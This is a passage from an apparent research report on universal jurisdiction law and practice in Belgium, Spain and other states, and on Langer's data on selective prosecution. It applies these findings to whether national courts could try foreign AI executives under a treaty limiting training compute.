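The number of trials has stayed low. According to *Belgian Waffling on Universal Jurisdiction*, Mathias Holvoet, a former member of the federal prosecutor's office, blames a lack of specialised investigators, complicated jury trial procedure and a lack of political will. TRIAL International found in a 2022 briefing on Belgian law that only four prosecutors handled these cases in 2021.

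The third ground for jurisdiction in the 2003 Act, a treaty duty to prosecute, would matter most for an AI development offence. Nobody had yet relied on this ground when TRIAL International published its briefing. Parliament rewrote the rule in 2024 as Article 14/10 of the introductory part of the code of criminal procedure. The committee text, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Droit de la procédure pénale I* (2024), gives Belgian courts jurisdiction over any offence committed abroad if a rule binding on Belgium requires it in any way to submit the case to its prosecutors.

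In July 2025 two campaign groups told prosecutors that two Israeli soldiers suspected of war crimes in Gaza were at the Tomorrowland music festival, near Antwerp. Police found, questioned and released the men. According to Middle East Eye's *Israeli soldiers arrested in Belgium after war crimes complaint by rights groups*, the prosecutor's office said it might have jurisdiction under Article 14/10 because of the Geneva Conventions and the torture convention. The office later passed the complaints to the ICC. So Belgian police will still at least question visitors from a friendly country.

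If Belgium joined an AI treaty with a duty to prosecute or extradite, Article 14/10 would automatically give its courts jurisdiction, whereas the French parliament would have to add the treaty to a list. Belgium would still need to define the crime and its penalty in its own law. Article 14/10 does not require the act to have been a crime where it took place, so Belgium could prosecute an executive whose training run was legal in Texas. However, the prosecutor could close the case in favour of the American courts, which are independent and fair, even though they would have no offence to try. Closing the case would arguably breach the treaty, but nobody in Belgium could appeal the decision.

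### How an AI offence could meet the same end

The Belgian law allowed anyone to file a complaint. It failed when someone eventually filed one against a powerful defendant, the defendant's government threatened something Belgium valued, and parliament changed the law.

An AI treaty could largely avoid the first step. The offence has no individual victims, so few people could claim a right to go to an investigating judge unless parliament gave campaign groups that right. Those groups would then probably file complaints against the heads of all the largest AI companies within days. Leaving the decision to prosecutors would prevent this, but it would also make it harder for the French government to tell Washington that it had no control over a case.

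The second step would come sooner than it did in Belgium. Belgian judges spent six years on the Rwandan case, which caused no serious dispute with another government, before anyone filed a complaint against Sharon. The first foreign defendant in an AI case would probably have a powerful government behind them, because only a few companies can afford a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP and most are American or Chinese.

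Rumsfeld's threat required very little of the United States, and he made it before any Belgian judge had charged or arrested an American. France does not host NATO's headquarters, but the United States could threaten France's supply of AI chips, its access to American models or its exports. It could do so as soon as the French parliament began debating the offence, long before the executive travelled to Paris.

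A treaty would help most at the fourth step. Belgium could repeal the 1993 law in a few weeks because the law went well beyond what its treaties required. Even under American pressure, parliament kept jurisdiction over crimes that treaties obliged Belgium to prosecute. If the French parliament repealed an AI offence that a treaty required, France would breach the treaty, and other parties could sue where the treaty allowed it. To end the duty lawfully, France would have to withdraw from the treaty, which usually takes a year's notice.

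That would give the executive's case some protection from a sudden vote, but a prosecutor could still decide, after a call from the foreign ministry, that the evidence was too weak.

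## Spain's restrictions of 2009 and 2014

Spain kept a broad universal jurisdiction law for longer than Belgium did. Parliament narrowed it in 2009, after complaints from Israel, the United States and China. It narrowed the law again in 2014, within four months of a court order to arrest a former Chinese president. Foreign diplomats also lobbied Spanish prosecutors, who could ask a court to drop a case without any change in the law.

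### The law of 1985 and the Guatemala ruling

Article 23.4 of Spain's 1985 law on the judiciary let Spanish courts try foreigners for certain crimes committed abroad. *Contribution of Spain on the topic "The scope and application"* (2016), a statement to the UN by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Cooperation, reproduces the original list, which included genocide, terrorism, piracy, hijacking, drug trafficking and any other crime that a treaty required Spain to prosecute. The law did not require the suspect to be in Spain or the victims to be Spanish.

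These cases go to the National Court (Audiencia Nacional) in Madrid. One of its investigating judges takes the complaint, questions witnesses and can issue arrest warrants, and the court's criminal chamber hears appeals. The Spanish constitution lets citizens bring criminal cases in which they have no personal stake, a right known as popular action. Almost all the universal jurisdiction cases began this way, according to José Elías Esteve Moltó (2014) in *La Ley Orgánica 1/2014 de reforma de la jurisdicción universal*. Esteve Moltó, who teaches international law in Valencia, is not a neutral observer. He belonged to the legal team behind the complaint about Tibet, as Illari Aragón (2014) reported for the Bar Human Rights Committee, a group of English barristers.

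In 1999 Rigoberta Menchú, a Guatemalan winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, accused her country's former rulers of genocide against the Maya. Spain's National Court refused the case in 2000 because Guatemala's own courts might still act. In 2003 the Supreme Court also refused most of it, ruling that jurisdiction required a link to Spain, such as a suspect on Spanish soil or a Spanish victim.

The Constitutional Court overturned both decisions in September 2005. Article 23.4 contained no such conditions, and the judges held that adding them would make universal jurisdiction unrecognisable. The only limit in the text was that the suspect must not already have been acquitted, pardoned or punished abroad. Complainants had to offer serious and reasonable evidence, but not conclusive proof, that the courts where the crime took place were not acting.

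Even under this reading, few cases reached trial. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Cooperation explained that some suspects had immunity, that Spain sent others home to face proceedings there, and that other countries refused to extradite the rest, including Pinochet. By 2016 Spanish courts had convicted only one person in these cases, the Argentine naval officer Adolfo Scilingo, who had come to Spain voluntarily.

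### The complaints of 2009

After the Guatemala ruling, Spanish judges investigated officials from much more powerful countries. In January 2009, Judge Fernando Andreu opened a case about a 2002 Israeli bombing in Gaza. According to Esteve Moltó's *Requiem for Universal Jurisdiction in Spain* (2020), Israel's foreign minister, Tzipi Livni, complained to her Spanish counterpart, Miguel Ángel Moratinos, who promised at once to have the law changed.

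That spring two other judges took up complaints about torture at Guantánamo, one of which was against six members of George W. Bush's administration. The National Court's chief prosecutor, Javier Zaragoza, met a political adviser from the American embassy and then asked the court to reject the complaints. American diplomatic cables, which El País published in 2010, describe similar contacts over the case of José Couso, a Spanish cameraman whom American troops killed in Baghdad in 2003. The embassy pressed ministers and the attorney general, Cándido Conde-Pumpido, to have the case closed, and reported that the Spanish government's support was "total".

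China objected most openly. On 5 May 2009 the judge Santiago Pedraz asked China for permission to question three of its serving ministers about the 2008 crackdown in Tibet. Two days later China demanded "immediate and effective" measures to end the case. In June its embassy refused all judicial assistance and told the Spanish government to stop the proceedings for good.

Conde-Pumpido had by then dismissed such complaints as toys for people seeking the limelight. On 25 June the lower house of parliament approved a reform almost unanimously, and it took effect in November. The reform required a case to have a suspect in Spain, a Spanish victim or some other "relevant link" with the country. It also introduced subsidiarity, which required Spanish courts to defer if another country or an international court had begun an effective investigation. The deputy prime minister, María Teresa Fernández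 de la Vega, denied that this was a retreat, but supporters in parliament said it would prevent diplomatic conflicts.

Parliament probably acted in 2009 because of the foreign complaints, but it took the new conditions largely from the Supreme Court's 2003 judgment. Some Spanish judges had wanted limits ever since that judgment.

The reform ended Pedraz's investigation. The complainants argued that Spain's trade with China was a relevant link, but he ruled that the link had to be with Tibet. New complaints about Iraq and Burma also failed. Most of the older cases survived, often because they had a Spanish victim. For that reason, Klingler (2013), in *Spain's Not-Fully-Universal "Universal Jurisdiction" Statute Still Causing Diplomatic Headaches*, doubted that the amended law should still be called universal jurisdiction.

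### The arrest warrants for Chinese leaders

An older case about Tibet was among those that met the 2009 conditions, because one of the complainants, Thubten Wangchen, was a Tibetan who had become a Spanish citizen. The case concerned genocide, torture and other crimes from the 1970s onwards. The National Court had accepted it in January 2006, overruling the investigating judge, Ismael Moreno.

The investigation moved slowly. Moreno sent requests to question witnesses to at least seven countries, and India refused because it did not recognise universal jurisdiction. In May 2012 he was still unwilling to issue arrest warrants, because he and the prosecutor saw no evidence that tied the Chinese leaders to particular acts by the police. The complainants then submitted expert reports on the chain of command.

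In October 2013 the criminal chamber added Hu Jintao to the case, since he had lost his personal immunity when he left the presidency that March. On 18 November it ordered warrants for five other former leaders, including former president Jiang Zemin and former prime minister Li Peng. The judges inferred from the men's positions that they had probably taken part in the crimes.

China told Spain to "change the wrong decision". Zhu Weiqun, who chaired an ethnic and religious affairs committee of China's main political advisory body, dared the Spanish judges to go ahead. On 12 December a Chinese delegation visited the Spanish parliament and asked for an immediate political solution.

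Members of parliament from the governing People's Party introduced a bill on 17 January 2014. Because the bill did not come from the cabinet, the government did not have to obtain the usual opinions from the Council of State and the councils that represent judges and prosecutors. The bill also skipped the committee stage. Moreno finally issued the warrants on 10 February, and the next day China's foreign ministry said that the healthy development of relations depended on how Spain handled the matter, according to *Amending Spain's Universal Jurisdiction Statute*, a post by a retired American lawyer on the blog dwkcommentaries. The lower house passed the bill on 27 February over the objections of every other party. Organic Law 1/2014 appeared in the official gazette on 14 March.

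### The conditions crime by crime

The new law covered more crimes than the old one but gave each its own conditions. These are the most important:

| Crime committed abroad | When Spanish courts may try it |
|---|---|
| Genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes | The suspect is Spanish, habitually lives in Spain, or is in Spain after the authorities have refused extradition |
| Torture, enforced disappearance | The suspect is Spanish, or the victim was Spanish at the time and the suspect is in Spain |
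| Terrorism | Any one of eight links, including a victim who was Spanish at the time |
| Hijacking | The suspect is Spanish or the aircraft is registered in Spain |
| Offences under the convention on nuclear material | The suspect is Spanish |
| Any other offence that a treaty obliges Spain to prosecute | The circumstances set out in the treaty |

The law also covers foreigners in Spain whose extradition the authorities have refused, if a treaty requires Spain to try them. Only victims and public prosecutors may now start a case, so popular action is no longer available for these crimes. A Spanish court must normally drop a case if the state where the crime happened, or the suspect's own state, has begun proceedings. It may continue if the Supreme Court finds those proceedings a sham.

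A victim's Spanish nationality no longer helps establish jurisdiction over genocide, although it is enough for terrorism. In 2015 Spanish prosecutors brought a case against the leader of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, because one of the victims was a Spanish nun. The killings and torture described in the case might well have been crimes against humanity, but prosecutors had to classify them as terrorism for a Spanish court to have jurisdiction.

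The hurried drafting also had an apparently unintended effect. In April 2014, National Court judges released Syrian and Egyptian sailors caught with drugs in international waters, because the new law did not clearly cover them. The Supreme Court restored jurisdiction over such cases in July, relying partly on the law of the sea convention.

### What happened to the pending cases

Spain had about a dozen universal jurisdiction cases open in February 2014. The new law suspended them all until someone could show that they met its conditions. Several judges resisted. Three days after the law was published, Judge Pedraz refused to apply it to the Couso case, because the Fourth Geneva Convention obliges states to search for people suspected of serious war crimes, whatever their nationality.

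Moreno took the opposite view in the Tibet case and sent it to the criminal chamber. On 2 July 2014 the full chamber shelved it. None of the suspects was Spanish or in Spain, and Wangchen's torture complaint failed because he had become a Spanish citizen only after the events of 1987. Five judges disagreed, and four of them wrote that the majority had ignored the war crimes charges and had quoted a UN document out of context to show that Spain had no duty to prosecute. Moreno withdrew the arrest warrants nine days later.

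The Supreme Court rejected the appeal in May 2015, in a judgment written by Conde-Pumpido, the former attorney general. He thought the 2009 reform had not been restrictive enough, and he told judges to stop using the Geneva Conventions to keep such cases open. Pedraz closed the Couso case a month later.

Cases against alleged persecutors of the Falun Gong movement in China, American officials at Guantánamo and the Rwandan leadership also ended. Others continued because judges found a different ground for jurisdiction. Pedraz kept the Guatemala case open by treating it as a case of terrorism with Spanish victims. Another judge continued to investigate Moroccan officers over Western Sahara because it had been a Spanish province when some of the crimes took place.

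A case over the murder of six Jesuit priests in El Salvador in 1989 also continued on terrorism charges, because five of the priests were Spanish. The United States extradited one suspect, former colonel Inocente Montano, and in September 2020 the National Court sentenced him to 133 years in prison.

### Whether foreign pressure explains the reforms

The People's Party said that Spain needed the support of the international community before extending its criminal law into other states' territory. One of its MPs, Castillo Calvín, called the existing system "quixotic", saying that it tried to right wrongs but achieved nothing, and promised that the new one would be more effective. The government's lawyers later added that parliament, not individual judges, should decide how far Spanish jurisdiction extended.

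These arguments had some merit. The blog dwkcommentaries supported the reform, although its author had hoped to see the Jesuits' killers tried in Spain. He pointed out that many, if not all, of the defendants had never been in Spain, so the cases had produced warrants that nobody carried out. He also thought that the government, facing very high unemployment, could reasonably weigh trade with China against pursuing such cases.

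Esteve Moltó argues that only political interference by foreign governments can explain the two reforms. The evidence is strong for 2014. The party introduced its bill two months after the court ordered the warrants, rushed it through without the usual advice, and wrote a rule on victims' nationality that excluded Wangchen. According to Esteve Moltó, the foreign minister, José Manuel García-Margallo, admitted on television that the aim was to protect the 20 per cent of Spain's debt that China held. That figure seems too high, because an El País report that Esteve Moltó also quotes gives 20 per cent as China's share of the debt held abroad, or about 80 billion euros. This was still a large sum for a country just coming out of a debt crisis.

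His argument is less convincing for 2009, when the Supreme Court had already provided a domestic model and nearly every party voted for the reform. The reform also left most of the cases against Americans and Chinese open, so foreign pressure would be a poor explanation for it unless legislators misjudged its effect.

The United States used its military alliance with Belgium to apply pressure, while China relied on trade with Spain. Rumsfeld publicly said what funding he would withhold. China does not seem to have announced any specific penalty, and it hardly needed to, because Spanish ministers knew the value of Chinese investment. In both countries, parliament could end pending cases as well as prevent new ones, so judges who had resisted the pressure for years lost their jurisdiction within months.

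### The ruling of 2018 and the present position

The Socialists, who had passed the first reform, challenged the second in the Constitutional Court. The court upheld it more than four years later, on 20 December 2018. Conde-Pumpido, by then one of its judges, took part in the decision.

The court accepted that the law greatly narrowed universal jurisdiction and made things harder for victims. But it found that neither the constitution nor the international courts required a particular model, and that parliament had wide freedom to choose one. In the Guatemala case, the court had interpreted the 1985 text, which parliament was still free to change. Victims could turn to courts in other countries or ask their own state to go to the ICC. Esteve Moltó observed that Tibetans would have to ask China, which does not recognise the ICC.

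The judges did, however, hold that an ordinary judge may set aside a Spanish law in a particular case and apply a treaty that conflicts with it, which is close to what Pedraz had done. The Constitutional Court still rejected the existing complainants' appeals over Tibet, Falun Gong, Guantánamo, Couso and Rwanda during 2019. The European Court of Human Rights declared the Rwandan application inadmissible that December and dismissed the Tibetan ones a year later.

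Pedro Sánchez, who became prime minister in June 2018, promised to undo the restrictions, and his justice minister, Dolores Delgado, appointed experts to draft a new law. Their draft went beyond the 1985 law by adding the crime of aggression, some economic and environmental crimes, and liability for companies. The foreign ministry objected that it could directly harm relations with other states, and the government dropped it. The Socialists, the People's Party and the liberal Ciudadanos party then proposed returning to the links to Spain required by the 2009 law, but parliament dissolved in March 2019 before passing anything. The 2014 law appears to have remained the basis of Spanish practice since then.

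That law still allows cases against Spaniards. In October 2025 a National Court judge began investigating the chairman of Sidenor, a Spanish steelmaker, over sales to an Israeli arms manufacturer. The suspected offences include complicity in genocide or crimes against humanity.

### How Spanish law would treat an AI offence

If Spain joined the AI treaty and the American executive flew to Madrid instead of Paris, Spain would first have to add the offence to its criminal code. The clause in the last row of the table could then give Spanish courts jurisdiction without another change to Article 23.4, but only if the treaty obliged Spain to prosecute. In the drugs case of July 2014, the Supreme Court distinguished this clause from others for which a treaty's permission is enough. A treaty worded like the Harvard Sussex draft might therefore not give Spanish courts jurisdiction over the executive,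 because that draft arguably permits but does not require states to try foreigners for development abroad.

Parliament could also give the AI offence its own entry with narrower conditions, as it did for hijacking and nuclear material. The treaties on both require states to prosecute or extradite suspects, but Spanish law now covers foreigners found in Spain only after the authorities have refused to extradite them. Nobody could request the executive's extradition for a run that was legal in Texas, so Spain would have no request to refuse. A Spanish court might then lack jurisdiction over someone the treaty required Spain to prosecute, unless a judge was willing to apply the treaty directly.

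The Spanish rule on subsidiarity would suit an AI treaty better than the Belgian one, because a Spanish court would have to defer only to actual American proceedings, and there could be none. But without individual victims to file a complaint, only a public prosecutor could bring the case, and Spanish prosecutors opposed most of the cases described here.

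## Which suspects governments are willing to try

Belgium and Spain narrowed their laws after cases were brought against Americans, Israelis and Chinese, but Belgium continued to try Rwandans who had settled there. Máximo Langer, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a similar pattern worldwide. In *The Diplomacy of Universal Jurisdiction* (2011), he argues that governments weigh the damage a trial would do to their foreign relations. On his theory, they would be very unlikely to try the head of a large American AI company.

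### Costs and benefits for the prosecuting government

Human rights groups praise governments that hold universal jurisdiction trials, and voters who care about abuses abroad may reward them. But few voters put justice for foreigners ahead of their own income or safety, and a government can often satisfy concerned voters more easily by giving the victims asylum or deporting the suspect.

The drawbacks of prosecuting vary much more. Cases can be expensive. The investigation and two British trials of Faryadi Zardad, an Afghan warlord who had moved to London, reportedly cost 3 million pounds. The most serious drawback is usually pressure from the defendant's home state, which may lobby against the case, threaten the prosecuting country's investments or impose sanctions.

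Langer calls defendants "low-cost" if their home state is too weak to retaliate or does not want to. "High-cost" defendants have the support of a powerful state. He predicts that governments will bring only low-cost defendants to trial. If many countries agree that a group of suspects deserves punishment, trying them carries even less risk, because their home state would have to put pressure on all of those countries and would find few allies.

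### 1,051 complaints and 32 trials

To test this, Langer tried to find every universal jurisdiction complaint about genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or torture from 1961, when Israel tried the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, to June 2010. He counted each suspect separately and included cases that the authorities had opened themselves. Only 3 per cent led to a trial:

| Suspects | Complaints | Trials |
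|---|---|---|
| Nazis and their collaborators | 359 | 5 |
| Former Yugoslavs | 185 | 8 |
| Argentines | 121 | 1 |
| Rwandans | 87 | 11 |
| Americans | 55 | 0 |
| Chinese | 44 | 0 |
| Israelis | 44 | 0 |
| Afghans | 4 | 4 |
| All others | 152 | 3 |
| Total | 1,051 | 32 |

Three quarters of the people tried were Nazis, former Yugoslavs or Rwandans. Most governments wanted them punished, and their own states did not defend them. Nobody protested on behalf of the four Afghans or a Congolese defendant. Mauritania and Tunisia protested, but France tried their nationals in absentia and neither man had served any time. Adolfo Scilingo, the Argentine naval officer, was the only defendant who stood trial in person over his government's objections.

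Langer considered other explanations, but neither the quality of the evidence nor the absence of suspects can fully explain which suspects governments prosecute. The Nazi trials of the 1980s and 1990s depended on decades-old evidence, while well-documented crimes elsewhere never reached a court. Augusto Pinochet visited Britain twice before the trip on which police arrested him in 1998. Amnesty International tried to have him arrested both times, but a magistrate refused a warrant on one visit and the attorney general declined to act on the other.

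Langer had no independent measure of how much political trouble a trial would cause. He judged it mainly from the defendant's nationality and whether the home state protested, but a state may stay silent just because the defendant is obscure. Suspects whose trials would cause little trouble are also more likely to live in Europe, within reach of the police, so the effects of politics and location are hard to separate. Even so, practical obstacles alone are unlikely to explain why 143 complaints against Americans, Chinese and Israelis produced no trial.

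### The growth in trials after 2008

Langer later extended the survey to the end of 2017 with Mackenzie Eason, a political scientist. In *The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction* (2019), they found that national courts completed 8 trials between 1988 and 1997, 18 in the next ten years and 34 in the ten years after that. The ICC finished only seven in that last decade, including two that it ended early. Complaints fell in Spain after 2009 but rose in Germany, France, the Nordic countries and Argentina.

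Almost all of the apparent growth in complaints, from 503 in 1998–2007 to 815 in 2008–2017, comes from 300 suspects whom Langer and Eason estimated from Germany's structural investigation of Syria. The figures for trials are much more reliable because trials are public.

Langer and Eason attribute the growth partly to specialised police units and to laws that countries passed when they joined the ICC. Witnesses and suspects also came to Europe among the refugees, and governments often could not deport a suspect to a country at war. These changes made trials easier, but they did not make governments more willing to bring risky cases. Almost all the recent defendants already lived in the country that tried them.

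In *Universal Jurisdiction is Not Disappearing*, Langer describes this as a shift from the "global enforcer" idea of universal jurisdiction, under which a state may pursue the worst criminals wherever they are, to the "no safe haven" idea, under which it only refuses to shelter them. The American executive in the example case fits neither idea well, since someone visiting Paris for a few days of meetings is not looking for shelter there.

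### Suspects who fled and suspects with protection

Migrants can report crimes, testify and press politicians to act. In 2022 Langer and two political scientists tested whether migration explains where cases arise. They paired each country with every other and recorded, for each year, whether the first had opened a case against a national of the second. This happened in about 0.05 per cent of the combinations. The estimated yearly chance of a case was practically zero when no migrants from the second country lived in the first, and about 0.08 per cent when around 300 did.

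The study also supports Langer's theory. Countries were less likely to open cases against nationals of a military ally or a major power, although trade between the two countries made no measurable difference. The link with migration was clear for opening a case but weaker for arrests and trials. The researchers had to estimate migration between censuses and did not know the nationality of about a third of the suspects.

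Prosecutors of an AI development offence would get little help from migrants. Many Americans live in France, but they did not move there to escape AI development, and few would know anything about a training run.

EJIL: Talk!'s *The Uneven Application of Universal Jurisdiction* summarises newer research that separates suspects "living with impunity" under their government's protection from those "living in fear" of it. Of 1,013 complaints against named people, 78 per cent concerned protected suspects, but those living in fear were more than ten times as likely to be arrested and about thirty times as likely to stand trial. Part of this gap arises because people who flee often settle in the country that later prosecutes them. Politics also contributes, as in 2009, when German police arrested a Rwandan militia leader after pressure from Rwanda's government.

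Eugene Kontorovich, then a law professor at George Mason University, argues in *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction* (2019) that states use universal jurisdiction when they have a stake of their own. In piracy cases the stake was usually their own shipping or trade, and in recent human rights cases it was the presence of suspected criminals whom they could not lawfully send home.

This account gives supporters of an AI treaty more hope than Langer's does. If a French government believed that a superintelligence built in Texas could kill people in France, it would have more at stake than in any torture trial. Langer's theory also allows for this, since a government would benefit much more from protecting its own population than from punishing crimes against foreigners. But ministers and voters would have to take the danger seriously enough to accept immediate economic losses.

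### How governments control access to the courts

Langer compared five European countries and found that those whose governments had more control over prosecutions opened cases against defendants whose trials would do less harm to foreign relations. Of the five, Germany gave its government the most control. The federal prosecutor answers to the justice minister and may drop a case about a crime abroad if continuing would seriously harm Germany. Victims cannot challenge that decision in court.

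After the German code took effect in 2002, people filed more than 60 complaints under it, but by early 2010 prosecutors had opened formal proceedings against only three suspects. One of the complaints accused Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. In February 2005, two days before Rumsfeld was due at a security conference in Munich, the prosecutor dismissed the complaint, saying there was no sign that the United States would fail to investigate. The prosecutor rejected a second complaint, filed after Rumsfeld resigned, partly because Rumsfeld was not in Germany and nobody expected him there.

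In England and Wales, the attorney general, who is a government minister, must consent before a universal jurisdiction case goes to trial. By 2010 only two defendants had stood trial, Zardad and a man who had murdered Jews in Belarus during the Second World War. But until 2011 anyone could ask a magistrate for an arrest warrant without the government's permission. In 2005 the Israeli general Doron Almog learned of a warrant for his arrest while his plane was in London, and he flew home without getting off. Another magistrate issued a warrant for Tzipi Livni, Israel's former foreign minister, in December 2009 and withdrew it after learning that she was not in the country.

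Israel protested, and British ministers promised to change the rule. The Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011 requires a private complainant to get the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the prosecution service, before a magistrate can issue a warrant in these cases. The director is not a minister, so the consent requirement is partly a check on weak evidence, but it also removed the main way a private person could surprise the government with an arrest. Langer and Eason report that when Livni planned a visit in 2014, Britain also granted her temporary diplomatic immunity.

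The United States has protected visitors in a similar way. In March 2000 American agents questioned Tomás Anderson Kohatsu, a Peruvian intelligence official accused of torture, at a Houston airport and wanted to arrest him. The State Department said he had diplomatic immunity, and the agents let him go.

If Britain or Germany joined an AI treaty, the American executive's lawyers would probably try to persuade the official who decides on prosecutions before arguing in court. The treaty could forbid its parties to drop a case for diplomatic reasons, but this would be hard to enforce.

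### African complaints of selective prosecution

In 2008 a Spanish judge charged 40 Rwandan officers, some of them close to President Paul Kagame. French warrants for other Rwandan officials had already angered African governments. That summer the African Union accused European judges of abusing universal jurisdiction against African leaders, and called on its members not to carry out the warrants. African states put universal jurisdiction on the agenda of the UN General Assembly in 2009, and governments have argued about it there ever since. Smith thinks the absence of Western defendants strengthens the accusation of neocolonialism.

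Langer's first survey partly supports the criticism. By its figures, Africans were the subject of about 14 per cent of complaints but made up 44 per cent of the people tried. Langer and Eason reply that more than half of all trials up to 2017 were of defendants from other continents, and that most of the Africans had moved to the prosecuting country before their cases began. In the last ten years of their data, however, the African share of trials rose to 53 per cent.

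Most of the African defendants in the first survey were Rwandans whose government wanted them prosecuted. This suggests that European governments chose suspects without protection, many of whom happened to be African. The African Union could fairly answer that its members' officials also have less protection than Americans do.

The African Union did not reject trials under universal jurisdiction altogether. In 2006 it told Senegal to try Hissène Habré "on behalf of Africa", and it later helped to set up the court that convicted him. In 2014 South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the police to investigate torture in Zimbabwe, although the suspects were not in South Africa. An Argentine judge has issued warrants for two dozen Spaniards over crimes committed under the dictator Francisco Franco. Spain, which had tried an Argentine officer a few years earlier, refused to extradite any of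 them.

### Gaza and the American sanctions

Complaints about the war in Gaza have put governments under the same pressure as the earlier cases against Livni and Almog. In January 2025 a Brazilian judge ordered police to investigate an Israeli soldier on holiday there, after a complaint from the Hind Rajab Foundation, a Belgian campaign group. Israeli diplomats helped the soldier leave, and Israel's army then began hiding the names and faces of most soldiers who speak to the media. Belgian police questioned two soldiers that July, but neither country put anyone on trial.

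The United States reacted much more strongly when the ICC issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump authorised sanctions in February 2025, and by the end of that year they covered eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors, as well as three Palestinian human rights groups that had supported its work. The sanctions freeze any American assets and forbid Americans to do business with those listed. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge under sanctions, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that some European banks had become unwilling to deal with him.

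These sanctions targeted an international court, but the United States has also punished a national judge. In July 2025 it sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court, who was overseeing the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro and had ordered American social media companies to block accounts. It lifted the sanctions in December, the same month it barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the country because of his role in regulating American platforms. A French judge who signed a warrant for the head of an American AI company could therefore expect personal consequences.

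### Why the Syrian trials were different

The trials of Syrian officials drew no comparable retaliation, as far as is publicly known. Assad could do little to the countries that tried his officers. Russia, his ally, could have done much more, but it does not seem to have punished any of those countries. It may have valued Assad's government without caring what happened to a colonel who had deserted it.

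Sweden had a worse experience with Iran. In 2019 Swedish police arrested Hamid Nouri, a former Iranian prison official, when he arrived in Stockholm on a private visit. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2022 for his part in the mass execution of prisoners in 1988. Iran called the trial illegal and, a few months before the verdict, arrested Johan Floderus, a Swedish diplomat working for the EU. In June 2024, when Nouri had served less than five years, Sweden released him in exchange for Floderus and another Swede. The United States and China are far more powerful than Iran and could put more pressure on a government that tried their officials.

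Germany was confident enough after its trials over crimes in Syria to widen its law in August 2024. Victims of war crimes and crimes against humanity can now join a trial alongside the prosecution, and the code covers more forms of sexual violence. But parliament did not change the federal prosecutor's discretion over which cases to pursue, so the amendments only make it easier to try the kind of defendant Germany was already trying.

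### What it would cost to try an AI executive

The leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so trying their executives would damage relations with a powerful government. Both governments see AI as a source of economic and military power, and would probably regard a foreign trial as an attack on a national industry. Most governments find it embarrassing to defend a torturer in public, but the United States could openly defend an executive whose training run was legal in Texas, and would probably win support from other countries outside the treaty.

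China has already shown how it might respond if another country tried a Chinese technology executive. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the technology company Huawei, in Vancouver at the request of the United States. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and it later restricted imports of Canadian canola. China denied any connection to Meng's arrest, but the two men flew home on the day she left Canada in September 2021. Canada was only carrying out an extradition treaty and had not planned to try Meng itself.

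The United States might have a newer form of pressure. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the American AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to a Lawfare article from October. If the government can make a company withdraw a model altogether, it could probably also make the company cut off one country. This is an inference, since Washington has not used such a power to stop a prosecution.

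The threat would be serious if French hospitals, banks and ministries depended on American models. It could take effect within hours, whereas tariffs take months to do much damage. Carrying it out would also hurt the United States, because American companies would lose French customers and other countries would look for suppliers they could trust. France has its own AI developer, Mistral, and could also use models published for anyone to run.

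A treaty would also weaken this threat. If it covered the use of models trained above the ceiling, its parties would already have agreed to give those models up, so Washington could not threaten France by withholding them. It would have to withhold permitted models or the chips that run them. Export controls on chips would probably hurt France more in the long run, since it cannot easily replace Nvidia's products.

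### How a treaty could change the calculation

Governments would face these consequences somewhat differently under a treaty. A French minister could tell Washington that France had a legal duty to act and that another party to the treaty could sue France if it did nothing. Belgian ministers could not make that argument in 2003. The duty might also help a prosecutor resist pressure from a minister.

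The record of the torture convention suggests that a treaty duty alone does not ensure trials. The convention has bound most of Europe since the late 1980s. Many of the complaints in Langer's survey alleged torture, but none of those against American, Chinese or Israeli suspects led to a trial. Many of these suspects never visited the country concerned, so the duty did not apply to them. But governments also found reasons to let visiting suspects leave, and no other state party sued them for it.

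Parties could instead share the cost. Langer and Eason describe how Senegal negotiated with foreign donors for a budget of 8.6 million euros to try Habré. An AI treaty could have a similar fund. Sharing the effects of sanctions would be harder, but a 2023 law lets the EU respond jointly, for example with tariffs, when another country uses economic pressure to change a member state's policy. The EU had not used the law by the end of 2025. A treaty could also oblige all parties to support the one that made the arrest with replacement chips or access to their models.

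Without such an obligation, each party would prefer that another party arrest the executive. All of them would benefit if the arrest deterred other developers, but only the party that made it would have to deal with the American response. A government might even warn the executive not to come, and probably nobody else would find out. If all the parties were willing to make the arrest, the United States would have to threaten all of them, which would be harder and less convincing.

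A home state that has joined the treaty would have less reason to object. But French courts would mainly get the cases that such a state did not want to try itself, and it might still retaliate, though this would be harder to justify. There would be exceptions, such as a government that is unable to try its own most powerful company and quietly welcomes a trial elsewhere.

### AI suspects whom governments would try

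Some AI developers would be low-cost defendants:

- A developer who broke the ceiling in a country that had joined the treaty, then fled to avoid prosecution there.
- Someone who trained a model on smuggled or stolen computing power against the wishes of their own government.
- The head of a company in a small country outside the treaty, if no larger power cared about the company.
- A former executive or official whose protectors at home had lost power.

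Such people could exceed a low ceiling on training compute. The run in the example case would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but at the same chip prices a run just above 10^24 FLOP would cost little more than one million, which a start-up, a wealthy individual or a criminal group could pay. If the treaty made chips hard to obtain, people who still managed to train large models would often be acting without their government's support, like many of the suspects European courts have tried.

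National courts could therefore be useful against smaller developers, including some who moved abroad to escape the rules at home. If the danger comes mainly from the largest training runs, these trials would do little to reduce it. They would also look unfair. A court that imprisoned the founder of a start-up from a poor country for a million-dollar run, while the heads of American and Chinese companies travelled freely, would invite the complaint that the African Union made in 2008.

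## What an international tribunal would add

An international tribunal for AI offences might look fairer than national courts, because no single government would choose its defendants. It could also interpret the treaty, order states to cooperate, and spare any one country from having to face US opposition alone. The ICC has tried to do all of this for other crimes since 2002, so its record is the best guide to how well an AI tribunal would do.

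### Two verdicts on the same training run

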